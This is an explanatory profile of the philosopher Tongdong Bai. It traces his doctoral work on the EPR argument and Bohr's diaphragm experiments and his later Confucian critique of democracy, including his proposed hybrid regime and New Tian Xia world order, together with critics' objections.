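# Tongdong Bai: from physics at Peking University to Confucian political philosophy at Fudan

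## Who is Tongdong Bai, and what did he do in physics?

Tongdong Bai (白彤东, born in Beijing in 1970) is a Chinese philosopher and a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai. He is best known for arguing, in two English-language books published in 2012 and 2019, that Confucian thought can correct faults in democracy. He began with a first degree in nuclear physics at Peking University, followed by a master's there in the philosophy of science. He then wrote a doctoral dissertation on the philosophy of physics at Boston University. He taught at Xavier University in Cincinnati from 2003 to 2010 before moving to Fudan.

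Bai's later work draws on thinkers from the pre-Qin period, the centuries before the state of Qin unified China in 221 BCE. The old order of the Zhou kings was breaking up, rival states were at war, and teachers went from court to court with competing advice on how to govern. Confucius (551–479 BCE) taught that good order depends on the moral character of those who rule, and that people learn to care for others first within the family. Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BCE, held that everyone is born with the beginnings of compassion and that rulers are accountable for the people's welfare. He is the main classical source of Bai's political theory. Han Fei Zi, a Legalist of the third century BCE, thought virtuous rulers were too rare for a state to depend on. Legalists relied on law, reward and punishment instead of the ruler's virtue, and Han Fei Zi attacked the Confucians directly.

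### Training

The theses listed in Bai's *Curriculum Vitae* lean towards the ideas behind physics from the start. For his BS in nuclear physics (1989–1994), he wrote on the thought of Zhou Peiyuan, a theoretical physicist who worked on relativity and turbulence and later headed Peking University. His MA thesis (1994–1996) was "On the EPR Paradox". While a master's student, he also published two articles in Chinese journals. One was about the correspondence principle, Bohr's rule that quantum results must agree with classical ones where quantum effects are negligible. The other was about the "Needham problem", the question of why modern science arose in Europe and not in China.

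Bai was at Boston University from 1996 to 2004, including 2001–2002 as a graduate fellow of the Dibner Institute for the History of Science and Technology at MIT. Fudan University's page *Bai Tongdong* has the same dates. His dissertation, "Philosophy and Physics: Action-at-a-distance and Locality", was about whether one thing can affect another far away with nothing travelling between them. Locality is the principle that it cannot. He defended the dissertation on August 1, 2003, and received the degree in January 2004.

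It is not entirely clear who supervised him. Bai names four advisers: John Stachel, a physicist and Einstein scholar, whom he marks as "first reader"; the philosopher of science Robert S. Cohen; the logician Jaakko Hintikka; and Alisa Bokulich, a philosopher of physics. The philosophy department in Boston mentions none of them in its notice *BU Philosophy Alumnus Appointed to Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences*, and writes that Bai "worked with David Roochnik", a specialist in Greek philosophy. The two accounts need not conflict, since the department does not call Roochnik an adviser or a reader of the dissertation, but neither Bai nor the department explains Roochnik's role. Bai's list is more specific about the dissertation, and his joint work with Stachel is consistent with it.

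### The EPR argument

Much of Bai's work in physics goes back to a four-page 1935 article by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen. They accepted the predictions of quantum mechanics but argued that the theory gives an incomplete description of reality.

Quantum mechanics describes a system by a wave function, from which physicists calculate the probabilities of measurement results. Each measurable quantity has an operator, a mathematical object that acts on the wave function. Operators, unlike ordinary numbers, can give different results when multiplied in a different order. For the position x₁ and the momentum p₁ of one particle, in the same direction, the order does matter:

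x₁p₁ − p₁x₁ = iħ

Here i is the square root of −1 and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Because this difference, called the commutator, is not zero, no wave function gives the particle both a definite position and a definite momentum.

Two particles offer a way round. Consider the distance between them, x₁ − x₂, and their total momentum, p₁ + p₂. Operators that belong to different particles can change places freely, so the mixed terms cancel and only two commutators survive:

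(x₁ − x₂)(p₁ + p₂) − (p₁ + p₂)(x₁ − x₂) = (x₁p₁ − p₁x₁) − (x₂p₂ − p₂x₂) = iħ − iħ = 0

A single wave function can therefore give the pair a definite separation d and a definite total momentum P, even though neither particle has a definite position or momentum of its own. EPR wrote down such a wave function.

After the two particles interact and separate, an experimenter who measures x₁ can work out with certainty that x₂ = x₁ − d. An experimenter who measures p₁ instead can work out that p₂ = P − p₁. Neither experimenter touches particle 2. Under the criterion of reality that EPR proposed, if we can predict the value of a quantity with certainty, without disturbing the system, then something real in the system corresponds to that value. Particle 2 therefore has both a real position and a real momentum. Since no wave function contains both, the wave function leaves something out.

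This short version, the one most physicists know, has a gap. Nobody can measure x₁ and p₁ together, so nobody predicts x₂ and p₂ together, and being free to choose either measurement does not amount to making both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen Argument in Quantum Theory* identifies two further assumptions that EPR used without drawing attention to them. Separability means that each distant particle has a real state of its own. Locality means that a measurement on one particle cannot change what is real about the other. Given both, whatever a measurement on particle 1 would reveal about particle 2 must already have been real, whichever measurement the experimenter chooses.

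Einstein disliked the published text, which Podolsky had written, and told Erwin Schrödinger that formalism had smothered the essential point. His own later versions did not need the second quantity. Bai and Stachel also point out in *Bohr's Diaphragms* that position alone would be enough. If x₂ was real just before anyone measured x₁, the theory is incomplete because it assigns x₂ no definite value at that moment.

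### "Bohr's Diaphragms"

Niels Bohr answered EPR later in 1935 with a series of thought experiments. Bai and Stachel argue that many commentators have misunderstood the apparatus in these experiments and therefore misjudged Bohr's philosophy. Their paper was published in 2017 in the volume *Quantum Structural Studies*, but it is much older. The preprint lists Bai's address at Xavier and cites nothing later than 2006.

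A diaphragm here is a screen with one or more slits. Bohr measured all positions relative to a support so massive that a particle's kick doesn't noticeably move it. In his first arrangement, the experimenter bolts a one-slit diaphragm to this support. When a particle comes through, the experimenter knows its sideways position to within the width of the slit. The particle and diaphragm also exchange some sideways momentum, but it passes into the support, where nobody can track it, so the arrangement can measure only position.

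In the second arrangement the diaphragm hangs on springs and can recoil. The experimenter measures its momentum, lets the particle through, and then chooses between two measurements. Locating the diaphragm straight away shows where the slit was, and so where the particle was. Measuring the diaphragm's momentum again shows how much it recoiled, which gives the particle's momentum by conservation of momentum. Classical mechanics would allow both measurements, but in quantum mechanics each rules out the other. After the particle passes through, it and the diaphragm are entangled, meaning that they share one wave function that can't be divided into one for each. Bai and Stachel point out that this is already EPR's situation, with the diaphragm in place of one of the two particles.

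The third arrangement produces the EPR state. The movable diaphragm has two narrow parallel slits, and one particle goes through each. The distance between the slits fixes x₁ − x₂, but x₁ and x₂ are each undetermined because the diaphragm can move. The experimenter gets p₁ + p₂ from the particles' initial momenta and the diaphragm's momentum, measured before and after they pass through. The physics in Bai and Stachel's reading is sound on this point. Dickson (2001), in *The EPR Experiment*, had described the preparation in the same way. Drezet (2023), in *Why Bohr was wrong in his response to EPR*, cites Bai and Stachel and works out the case with a wave function for all three bodies. If the diaphragm's momentum changes from K₀ to K, the particles come out with x₁ = x₂ + d and with momenta that add up to K₀ − K.

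Bai and Stachel also find two difficulties that Bohr passed over, though neither is fatal. The first is that the separation between the particles changes at a rate that depends on their individual momenta, which the state leaves open, so anyone who wants to infer x₂ from x₁ must measure immediately after the slits. Bai and Stachel attribute this problem to EPR's choice of state; David Bohm's 1951 version, which uses the spins of two atoms, avoids it. The second difficulty concerns momentum. Suppose particle 1 next goes through a movable one-slit diaphragm that was initially at rest. If the diaphragm ends up with momentum P_D and the particle with p₁′, then p₁ was P_D + p₁′, and so p₂ = P − (P_D + p₁′). The experimenter therefore has to measure p₁′ as well as the recoil, a requirement Bohr never mentioned.

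### Was Bohr a positivist?

Positivism, in this dispute, is the view that a physical property is real only when someone measures it. The historian of science Mara Beller and the philosopher Arthur Fine attributed this view to Bohr in a 1994 essay. Bohr had explained the uncertainty relations by the physical disturbance that measurement unavoidably causes, but EPR had described a case in which no one disturbs particle 2. *Reconsidering Bohr's Reply to EPR*, another defence of Bohr, quotes Beller and Fine's conclusion that "a positivistic shift is the only salvageable version of Bohr's reply".

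Bai and Stachel begin their answer with the springs. The diaphragm suspended on them can be used to measure either position or momentum, and Bohr wrote explicitly in 1935, and again in 1949, that the choice remains open after the particle has passed. Beller, in *Quantum Dialogue* (1999), had treated the bolted diaphragm as the device for position and the suspended one as the device for momentum, and several writers more friendly to Bohr had done much the same. On that reading, the experimenter would have to choose what to measure before the particle arrived, and Bohr's example would not address EPR's argument, which requires a choice after the two systems have separated. The argument about the springs is the most secure part of the paper, because it rests on what Bohr wrote and on how the device would work.

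A second disagreement is about size. Beller and Fine argued that Bohr's idea of an indivisible whole covered a small object together with a large classical instrument, and could not extend to two small particles. Bai and Stachel reply that Bohr counted a thing of any size as part of the quantum system, rather than as an instrument, if the uncertainty relations for it affect the result. The bolted diaphragm is therefore an instrument, but it becomes an object under study when it is hung on springs.

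Bai and Stachel trace Bohr's denial that a quantum particle simply has a position to Planck's constant, which Bohr called the quantum of action. In classical physics, one can make the disturbance from a measurement negligible, or calculate it and subtract it. Neither is possible with the quantum exchange between object and instrument, and Bohr took this as a basic fact about nature, comparable to the speed of light in relativity. For him, position therefore has a meaning only within what he called a phenomenon, the whole process from the preparation of a system to the final record. But he never disputed that an electron has its mass, charge and spin independently of any experiment, as a positivist would be expected to do. His remark that the meaning of "physical reality" must rest on experiments and measurements echoed a sentence in the EPR paper. On Bai and Stachel's reading, Bohr and Einstein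 agreed that whatever exists must have measurable consequences, which is a much weaker claim than saying that only measured things exist.

This seems a fair defence against the charge of positivism, but it is more doubtful that it also saves Bohr's reply to Einstein. Bohr conceded that measuring particle 1 does not mechanically disturb particle 2, but claimed that it influences the conditions for predicting particle 2's behaviour, which he counted as part of physical reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which shares its wording with a 2004 text by Fine that Bai and Stachel attack, objects that an act in one place would then change reality at any distance, the kind of thing Bohr himself had called irrational. Bai and Stachel answer that Fine confuses nonlocality with non-separability, because the particles in an entangled pair have no separate states and so no influence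 has to travel between them. The distinction is real, but separability was one of EPR's premises. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen had seen that their conclusion could be avoided by letting the reality of particle 2 depend on what happens to particle 1, and wrote that "No reasonable definition of reality could be expected to permit this." Understood as Bai and Stachel suggest, Bohr's answer rejects the separability premise without showing that EPR were wrong to hold it.

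Drezet thinks the thought experiment itself goes wrong at the next step. To measure x₁, Bohr used an instrument attached to the support, which also reveals where the diaphragm was. In Drezet's calculation, this amounts to measuring the diaphragm's position instead of its final momentum, which destroys the correlation between the particles' momenta. EPR had asked for a measurement on particle 1 alone, and Drezet describes one using photons and microscopes. One observer records the position of photon 1 in the image plane, the other records the momentum of photon 2 in the focal plane, and the diaphragm keeps its measured momentum. EPR's dilemma then remains, and quantum mechanics is either incomplete or nonlocal. Drezet also objects that a rigid diaphragm would transmit a kick from one slit to the other instantly. Bai and Stachel had admitted that special relativity forbids perfectly rigid bodies,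 but defended them as legitimate idealisations in Newtonian mechanics. That defence is weak here, because EPR's argument depends on the two particles not influencing each other.

Kastner (2016), in *Beyond Complementarity*, a chapter of the same volume, tends to agree with Bai and Stachel about Bohr's intentions but objects to Bohr's physics. For an electron of about 20 million electronvolts and a diaphragm of one gram, Kastner puts the greatest possible recoil at around 10⁻¹⁷ metres per second, which nobody could measure without amplifying it. But if the diaphragm really is entangled with the electron, amplification would spread the indefiniteness to objects of visible size, as with Schrödinger's cat, which is neither definitely alive nor definitely dead. We never see such indefiniteness, and Bohr had no explanation for why. Bai and Stachel hardly discuss this problem, known as the measurement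 problem, though a footnote attributes it to treating the wave function as a picture of what exists.

### The book on Einstein, Bohr and Pauli

In 2009 Peking University Press published Bai's Chinese-language book on the subject, whose title he translates as *Tension of Reality: Einstein, Bohr, and Pauli in the EPR Debates*. Wolfgang Pauli, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, is a less expected choice than Einstein or Bohr because he took no leading part in the published exchange. But Schrödinger, who had been provoking colleagues with EPR's argument in the summer of 1935, thought Pauli's response was the best so far. Pauli at least admitted that it was disreputable to call the wave function a "state".

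Bai had been lecturing on Pauli for several years before the book came out. In 2005 he spoke in Cincinnati and Beijing on Pauli's criticism of "scientific philosophies". That December he spoke on Pauli's exchange with the psychologist Carl Jung, in a talk whose title attributed a "pessimistic realism" to Pauli and called reason and mysticism complementary. He spoke on this theme again at Peking University in June 2009. Another talk, which he gave in Beijing in 2007 and 2008 and in Wuhan in October 2009, examined James Cushing's argument that physicists' preference for Bohr's interpretation over Bohm's rival theory owed much to historical accident, since the two make the same predictions. Fudan University still lists the philosophy of physics among Bai's research areas.

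## How did he move into political philosophy, and from Xavier to Fudan?

Bai's October 2009 talk on Cushing is the last one on physics in his list of lectures. By then he had worked on political philosophy for about ten years, first as a graduate student in Boston and then as a professor in Cincinnati, so his work on the two subjects overlapped.

In the acknowledgments to his second English-language book, *Against Political Equality*, Bai (2020) recalls that he was interested in Western philosophy before university and chose physics partly to prepare himself for "serious philosophy". He discovered Chinese philosophy at Peking University by sitting in on classes and reading Feng Youlan, who wrote a standard history of the subject. Feng died soon after Bai arrived, but most of Bai's teachers of Chinese philosophy had studied with him. In Boston, Bai went to the seminars on Confucianism that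 Tu Weiming, a prominent modern Confucian, directed at Harvard.

Bai's teaching record supports his account of these early encounters, although, looking back from a book on Confucianism, he may give them more weight than they had at the time. He was teaching Chinese philosophy at Boston University in the summers of 2000 and 2001, at least two years before he defended his dissertation on locality.

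### Rosen, Dreben and Rawls

The two professors in Boston who influenced Bai most were Stanley Rosen and Burton Dreben, though he names neither among his dissertation advisers. Rosen was a Plato scholar and a former student of Leo Strauss, who believed that modern political thinkers had forgotten things the ancients understood. Dreben was a logician and a close friend of John Rawls, the best-known American liberal philosopher of the twentieth century.

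Bai learned from Dreben what he calls "antimetaphysics", a distrust of theories about the ultimate nature of things, and a way of reading Rawls that owed much to Wittgenstein. Rosen claimed to be a metaphysician, but both men read great books closely, as Bai later did with the Confucian classics. Rosen also left him with a question about the few and the many. Plato thought that only a few people could be fit to rule, while modern democracy relies on the many, and Rosen treated this as a central difference between ancient and modern thought. Bai returns to the question in his later criticism of democracy, and he writes that he found in Rosen a "kindred elitist" spirit.

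Bai was Rosen's teaching assistant for two courses between 1997 and 1999, one called "Politics and Philosophy". From 1999 to 2003 he helped edit a Chinese book series connected with the Harvard-Yenching Institute. Its first three volumes were on public reason (2000), Confucianism and liberalism (2001), and rationalism and its limits (2003). "Public reason" is Rawls's term for the kind of argument that citizens of any religion or philosophy could accept when they debate basic political questions.

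The first volume included Bai's interview with Rosen, which fills 53 pages in Chinese. An English version, "Being Smart: An Interview with Prof. Rosen on the *Republic*, Enlightenment, and Liberalism", appeared in the journal *Diotima* in 2001. This is the earliest publication on political philosophy that Bai lists. The three subjects in the title all concern the relation between the few and the many. In Plato's *Republic* a small class of philosophers rules the city, whereas Enlightenment thinkers hoped to spread knowledge to everyone, and liberalism gives every citizen the same basic rights.

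Bai's first listed talk on politics was about Rawls. He gave it in March 2002 at a Harvard-Yenching seminar on philosophy and Confucianism, during his fellowship year at MIT's institute for the history of science. Its title included the question "Does Liberal Democracy Need a Foundation?" and referred to a lesson from Rawls's later philosophy. He gave the talk again in May 2004 at Peking University, where he also spoke on quantum mechanics that month, and published it in Chinese in 2005.

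By the time of *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls had changed his view of how to justify liberal democracy. He started from the fact that people in a free society will never all agree about religion or the basis of morality. If democracy depended on Kant's idea of autonomy, that people are free because they give the moral law to themselves, a Catholic or a Confucian who rejected Kant would have no reason to support democracy. Rawls therefore made the basic political principles "freestanding". Citizens state them without relying on any one religion or philosophy, and each group then supports them for its own reasons.

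Bai applied this to an old dispute over whether Confucianism is compatible with rights. If believing in rights requires believing in autonomy, a Confucian has to either reject rights or rebuild Confucianism around a foreign idea. But if rights are freestanding, a Confucian can support them on Confucian grounds, such as compassion, without relying on Kant. Bai makes this argument in the last chapter of *Against Political Equality*, where he uses it to defend a form of animal rights. He names his 2005 article as one of the chapter's sources.

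Bai's argument draws more on Rawls's method than on his politics. Rawls counted an equal right to vote among the basic liberties, but Bai wants to limit the democratic part of liberal democracy while keeping the liberal part, mainly rights and the rule of law. He therefore calls his approach a "revised" version of Rawls's. One of his critics' main objections is that the two parts can't be separated so easily.

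By 2008 Bai was criticising Rawls as well as borrowing from him. He gave a talk titled "A Criticism of Later Rawls and a Defense of a Decent (Confucian) People" in Chicago that April, and later in Beijing and Hong Kong. Rawls used the term "decent people" in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) for a society that is not a liberal democracy but is peaceful, respects basic human rights and consults its members. He thought liberal societies should tolerate such peoples, without regarding them as equally just.

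### The years at Xavier

Despite these interests, Bai decided to write his dissertation on the philosophy of physics "for a few reasons", which he does not give. He became an assistant professor at Xavier in 2003 and says he "finally switched" to political and Chinese philosophy there.

The switch was risky because Bai was on the tenure track, a probationary period of several years that ends in either a permanent post or dismissal. Most American universities base that decision largely on publications, and he was starting again in a field where he had few. Bai writes that he would not have dared to change subjects if the department and its former chair, Robert Rethy, had not let junior staff follow their interests without forcing them to publish. He calls Xavier his "second graduate school" and compares his time there to a German habilitation, a second major research project that scholars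 in Germany have traditionally completed before becoming professors.

His talks and publications fit this account. In 2005 he was still speaking mostly about Pauli. In March 2006 he gave two papers on Chinese thought at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association, one on being and non-being in the *Laozi*, the founding text of Daoism, and the other called "A Mencian Version of Liberal Democracy". When he spoke on the latter subject in Beijing that September, "liberal" in the title had become "limited", which better describes what he went on to propose. That month he also gave a talk at Peking University on the history of the EPR problem.

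Bai lists no English-language journal articles before 2008, and then five in two years. The article on limited democracy came out in March 2008. Two others were on the *Laozi*, one of them about its ideal of ruling without forcing things. A fourth addressed a dispute over whether Confucian loyalty to family encourages corruption, and the fifth discussed animal and human rights. In *Against Political Equality*, Bai names articles from 2005 to 2009 among the sources of five of the nine chapters. He says he first developed his criticism of democracy in the 2000s, when the only politicians he could point to as examples were George W. Bush and Sarah Palin.

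A second influence in this period was Daniel A. Bell, a Canadian political theorist who has long worked in China. Bell's writing gave Bai the idea of a hybrid regime, a government that combines elected bodies with bodies selected on merit. Bai reviewed Bell's *Beyond Liberal Democracy* for the journal *Ethics* in 2007. He had become book review editor of *Dao*, a journal of comparative philosophy, in 2006.

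Bai lists courses he taught at Xavier on symbolic logic, the philosophy of science, the theory of knowledge, twentieth-century analytic philosophy, introductory ethics and Chinese philosophy. He also taught one there called "Democracy and Its Critics", and later offered a course on the same theme at Fudan.

### "A New Mission of an Old State"

Bai published his first book on political philosophy in Chinese in 2009. Its English title is *A New Mission of an Old State*, and according to its subtitle, it examines how classical Confucian political thought compares with other traditions and why it still matters. The Berggruen Institute's profile, *Tongdong Bai*, lists it beside his book on Einstein, Bohr and Pauli, which the same press published that year.

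The main title comes from the *Book of Odes*, an ancient collection of poems that became a Confucian classic. The original line described Zhou, an old state that had received a new mandate to rule. In Bai's title, the old state is Confucianism, and its new mission is to be useful in the contemporary world. The 191-page book grew out of a few articles, most of them in English. Bai also tried out its ideas in talks at universities in Beijing and in a week of lectures at Wuhan University.

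Five of the talks he gave at Wuhan in June 2008 show what he was working on just before the book. One was on his Mencian democracy, one on animal and human rights, and one on the *Laozi*. The other two compared Confucian and Greek thought. The first of these, on a person's duties in an unjust state, contrasted Socrates, who stayed in Athens and accepted an unjust death sentence, with Confucius, who left his home state to look for a better ruler. The second was on private and public life. Plato's *Republic* takes families and property away from the city's guardians so that they will care only for the city, while the Confucians relied on family life to teach that care.

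Bai later came to think the book "reactive" because it took the dominance of liberal democracy for granted and focused on whether Confucianism was compatible with it. He also admits that its comparative studies seem to lack a common thread. But he still prefers its approach, which he took from the later Rawls, to that of the overseas New Confucians, which he finds more forced. These philosophers, such as Mou Zongsan, worked mainly in Hong Kong and Taiwan after 1949 and argued that Confucian moral thought, properly developed, leads to democracy. Bai did not want Confucianism to be only a "cheerleader" for liberal democracy, and the 2009 book already contained an early version of the hybrid regime.

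That criticism seems fair, because asking only whether Confucianism is compatible with democracy already treats democracy as the standard. The English version therefore became a different book. Bai finished a first draft and expected to complete the publisher's revisions in about a month, by August 2012, but they took another five years. He had come to believe that Confucius and Mencius were already facing problems much like those of early modern Europe, which gave him a reason to compare their solutions with liberal democratic ones on equal terms.

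Although the 2009 book was in Chinese, two English-language journals reviewed it. Ellen Zhang's *Book Review* (2010) appeared in *Dao*, and the *Journal of Chinese Philosophy* published a second review in 2014.

In November 2010 Bai published "Moral Metaphysics or Political Philosophy?", a long article on the question behind the book, in the Chinese journal *Open Times*. In the subtitle he asked whether the Confucian revival should mean a new state with an old mission or an old state with a new one. "Moral metaphysics" was Mou's name for his own project, a theory of ultimate reality that begins from moral experience. On that approach, anyone who wants to revive Confucianism has to start with the human mind and its place in the universe, and work towards politics from there. Political philosophy starts instead with practical questions. The three that Bai considers basic are who has the right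 to rule, what holds a state together, and how states should deal with one another.

Bai's later books approach Confucianism through politics, which suits what he had learned from Dreben and Rawls. A reader can judge whether a Confucian institution would govern well without accepting a Confucian theory of the universe. But this approach leaves out much of what mattered most to the Confucians of the Song and Ming dynasties (tenth to seventeenth centuries), who thought good government depended on understanding the moral order of the world.

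### The move to Fudan

Bai went back to China regularly while he was at Xavier. He taught for a month at Peking University in 2004 and at Renmin University in Beijing in 2008. In 2009 he joined the editorial board of the *Fudan Political Philosophy Review*, and that September he gave his talk on limited democracy at Fudan. He joined its School of Philosophy as a professor in spring 2010.

Bai left Xavier soon after a promotion. He gives his position there in 2009–2010 as "Associate Professor, Tenured", but Fudan University's English staff page lists it as "tenure track", which would mean he did not yet have a permanent post. This is probably a translation error, since the same page lists his earlier post as "Lifetime Track", which looks like a literal translation of the Chinese term for tenure track. The World Economic Forum's profile also lists him as a former tenured associate professor.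 If he did have tenure, he gave up a permanent job in the United States within about a year of getting it.

Bai thanks two colleagues at Fudan for helping him with the move: Sun Xiangchen, who later became dean of the school, and Hu Huazhong, then its party secretary. He describes the school as a nurturing place to work, much as he describes Xavier, but does not say why he returned to China.

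## What do his two English-language books argue, and what do critics say?

Zed Books published Bai's first book in English, *China: The Political Philosophy of the Middle Kingdom*, in 2012, while he was still rewriting the second. Both books depend on the unusual historical claim that China entered an early form of modernity almost two thousand years before Europe.

### An early modernity in China

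Bai argues that China became modern in antiquity. He rejects the familiar account that the West and Japan defeated China in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because they had become modern and China had not. Under the Zhou kings, much as in medieval Europe, nobles of different ranks governed small communities whose members knew one another. From about 770 BCE this order collapsed, leaving a few large states full of strangers, in which people could move about and commoners could rise. Commoners also filled the armies, and iron tools changed farming. Bai thinks his claim is easy to defend if rational bureaucracy is what makes a state modern, as the sociologist Max Weber held. Replying to critics in *A Moderate, A-metaphysical, and Hierarchical Proposal to Save Liberal Orders*, Bai (2022) distinguishes "modernity 1.0", which lasted in Europe from about 1500 to 1800, from the industrial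 modernity that followed, and claims only the first for ancient China.

In the 2012 book Bai therefore presents the pre-Qin schools as rivals with different answers to the same problem. The Confucians wanted to keep a hierarchy but fill it by merit instead of birth, and to bind strangers together through compassion. The Daoists preferred to go back to small states like the ideal one in the *Laozi*, whose few people can hear the dogs and roosters of the next village but never visit it. The Legalists accepted the large state and designed its laws for ordinary selfish people. Bai compares the three schools with modern thinkers such as Rousseau and Rawls, and covers everything after the pre-Qin period in one short chapter.

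Some reviewers welcomed the book as an original introduction to early Chinese thought, but Michael Nylan, a historian of early China, criticized it in a 2013 review. Warp, Weft, and Way, a blog on Chinese philosophy, called the review "relentlessly critical" and quoted its conclusion about an "enormous chasm" between Euro-American and mainland Chinese scholarship.

The book is weakest on the later empire. Bai writes that China absorbed its neighbours largely by converting them to a culture they found superior, which is hard to reconcile with the Qianlong emperor's destruction of the Zunghar Mongols in the eighteenth century. He also writes that, largely because of Confucianism, China's regimes have never been authoritarian, past or present. He blames the harsher features of the last dynasty on its foreign founders, but the founder of the Ming dynasty, who was Han Chinese and supported Confucian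 scholars, had tens of thousands of officials executed.

### For the people, but not by the people

Bai worked out the Confucian answers at length in *Against Political Equality*, which Princeton University Press published at the end of 2019. He starts with Mencius's view that everyone is born with the same potential to become a sage, but few people fulfil it. Mencius partly blamed governments. He said that people without a secure livelihood cannot keep to what is right, and that a ruler who then punishes their crimes has "set a trap" for them. Bai concludes that the state owes everyone food, shelter, education and, today, basic health care.

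Bai thinks that even when the state has done all this, most people will remain unable to make sound political decisions. He calls this a fact of life and admits that Mencius never explained it. In the 2022 reply he adds only that his own experience has repeatedly confirmed it. His argument depends heavily on this premise, because without it equal potential would be a reason for better schools and then for democracy.

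Bai uses Lincoln's phrase about government of, by and for the people to show how much of it Mencius would accept. Mencius would readily agree with "for the people." He once asked King Xuan of Qi what a man should do about a friend who had promised to look after his wife and children but let them go cold and hungry. The king said the man should break with his friend. Mencius then asked what should happen when a whole kingdom is badly governed, and the king looked around and changed the subject. On another occasion, Mencius told him that killing a tyrant is not regicide, because a tyrant has already cut himself off from the people.

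Whether the state is also "of the people" is less clear. Mencius said that Heaven gives the throne, but that Heaven sees and hears through the people's eyes and ears. Bai takes this to mean that the people own the state, as someone can own a business and leave others to run it. The political theorist Joseph Chan thinks early Confucians rejected popular ownership, and Bai concedes that his own version is thin. He was cautious again in September 2026, when he told John Vandaele, in MO* Magazine's *A dose of Confucianism can protect the rule of law from populism*, that Confucians can argue about the "of the people" part.

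Bai insists that Mencius did not support government "by the people". In the *Mencius*, the sage king Yao recommends Shun as his successor, and the people accept Shun after watching him work for twenty-eight years. A later candidate, Yi, had only seven years to prove himself and lost to the old king's son. When the people want an official dismissed or executed, the ruler must investigate before he acts. Mencius also said that those who work with their minds should rule those who work with their muscles. Bai doesn't take this literally, and puts many of today's scientists, doctors and engineers in the second group because their jobs leave them little time to learn about public affairs. On this view, people can judge whether they are satisfied with their government, but not which policies have made or will make them satisfied.

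This is a careful reading of Mencius, who never gives the people themselves the right to remove a ruler. But Mencius had never heard of elections, as Bai acknowledges, so his silence about them cannot settle what a modern Confucian should think.

Bai had already made much of this argument in his 2008 article "A Mencian Version of Limited Democracy". He argued that Confucianism is compatible with a "thin" version of liberal democracy but gives reasons to criticise thicker ones. He cited decades of opinion research on how little voters know, and discussed Bruce Ackerman and James Fishkin's proposal for a national holiday on which each voter would receive $150 to spend the day discussing the issues. He also wanted China to be more democratic, with village elections free of official interference, direct elections in towns and even counties, referendums on some national questions, and legal protection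 for basic liberties. He wrote that China did none of this satisfactorily.

### The hybrid regime

In the 2019 book, Bai blames four faults of democracy on the principle of one person, one vote. Alan Patten, a political theorist at Princeton, summarizes them in *Democracy or Hierarchy?*, part of a 2021 symposium in the *Review of Politics*. According to Patten, Bai thinks that voters choose leaders they like over leaders with merit, neglect foreigners and future generations (who have no vote), override the legitimate interests of minorities, and know very little about politics. Many democratic theorists see the same faults and propose to fix them with more equality or more deliberation. Bai considers this inadequate because he doesn't expect well-informed and fair-minded citizens ever to be a majority.

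Bai instead proposes a hybrid regime in which everyone takes part in local decisions, since these concern matters people know. Above the local level, the legislature has two houses. Voters elect the lower house on equal terms. Members of the upper house are chosen on merit, which they might show through examinations or experience, and they check the popular will. Bai offers these arrangements as illustrations, and other institutions could serve the same purpose. The regime keeps liberal protections such as free speech.

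Someone in Paris once asked Bai why he didn't propose rule by the meritorious alone. Bai now answers that the elected lower house brings in a range of views that experts may lack. Some defenders of democracy argue that a varied group can solve problems better than a group of the ablest individuals, and he thinks the lower house has that advantage.

Bai defends the unequal part with an idea from Rawls, whose "difference principle" permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. Bai applies the same test to political power, so that some people may have more of it if everyone else, especially the worst-off, is better governed as a result. He also says that Rawls never treated one person, one vote as a basic human right, which is true of the short list of human rights in *The Law of Peoples*. But within liberal societies, Rawls gave the basic liberties, including an equal vote,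 priority over the difference principle, so he would not have allowed Bai's use of it.

### Unequal care and the world order

The second of Bai's basic questions is what can hold a society of strangers together. His answer begins with a thought experiment in which Mencius asks whether you would feel alarm if you suddenly saw a small child about to fall into a well. In *The global order must be rebuilt without the fantasy of equality*, a 2026 article for the Institute of Art and Ideas in London, Bai gives three reasons the example works so well. A baby cannot have done anything to deserve its fate, there is no time to calculate, and Mencius asks only what people would feel, not what they would do.

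Bai argues that compassion is universal but fragile, and that family life has to strengthen it. A child who saves a sweet for her baby sister has begun to care about someone besides herself. From there, care can spread to strangers, to the dead and the unborn, and even to animals, plants and things. But it never becomes equal for everyone. Even a person of perfect compassion, he writes, would save a drowning daughter before a drowning stranger.

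The obvious worry is that this excuses favouritism. In a passage of the *Analects*, a duke praises a man who reported his father for taking a sheep, and Confucius replies that fathers and sons should cover for each other. In the 2022 reply, Bai points out that the crime was petty. He argues that the son has duties to both his father and the sheep's owner, and should look for a way to meet both. Bai accepts that there may be no good compromise in the gravest cases, such as one involving a ticking bomb.

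Bai bases his model of international relations on the same unequal care, and calls it the New Tian Xia order after the classical idea of "all under heaven". States continue to exist, and citizens may put their own country first but may not disregard everyone else. The order is a hierarchy in which, according to the publisher's description of Bai's book, a state's rank depends on how humane it is to its own and other peoples. Bai builds here on the old Confucian distinction between *xia*, the civilised, and *yi*, the barbarians.

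He presents this as a middle way between the nation-state model and cosmopolitanism, both of which he considers failures. Nation-states pursue their own interests by definition, so they support globalisation only while it benefits them, and he thinks the United States no longer believes it does. Cosmopolitans put universal human rights above sovereignty, but in Bai's view the resulting interventions in Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya and Syria seem to have caused more misery than they relieved. Milder projects such as the European Union and the world market have run into inequality, failures of integration and populism at home.

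Bai's own rule is that "humane responsibility overrides sovereignty". It allows some interference that most liberals would not consider, such as in the politics of a well-run democracy whose pollution endangers other countries. It is much stricter about war, and justifies an invasion only if people are suffering so badly that they would welcome any invader who came solely to free them, and only if their liberation lasts and other peoples celebrate it. But he denies that a brutal state has an automatic right to defend itself.

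These conditions would rule out most of the wars Bai criticises, but they also give considerable discretion to whoever decides which states are humane. For military intervention, Bai suggests concrete tests such as mass starvation and genocide. By genocide he means the physical elimination of a people, not "so-called cultural genocide". These tests would therefore not justify invading a state that suppressed a minority's language and religion without killing its members, although that state might rank low in the hierarchy.

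### Who judges merit?

Bai lists three published replies to critics of the 2019 book, one from the *Review of Politics* symposium and two from 2022. The most practical objection, from Patten, is that whoever selects the upper house's members and judges their performance will have enormous power, and that loyalty to the selectors is likely to become the real qualification. Successful people may also find it hard to see things as the less fortunate do. Patten complains that Bai describes voters as they are but officials as they ought to be. Patten thinks a corrupt democracy would at least be tolerable, while a corrupt hierarchy would be much worse.

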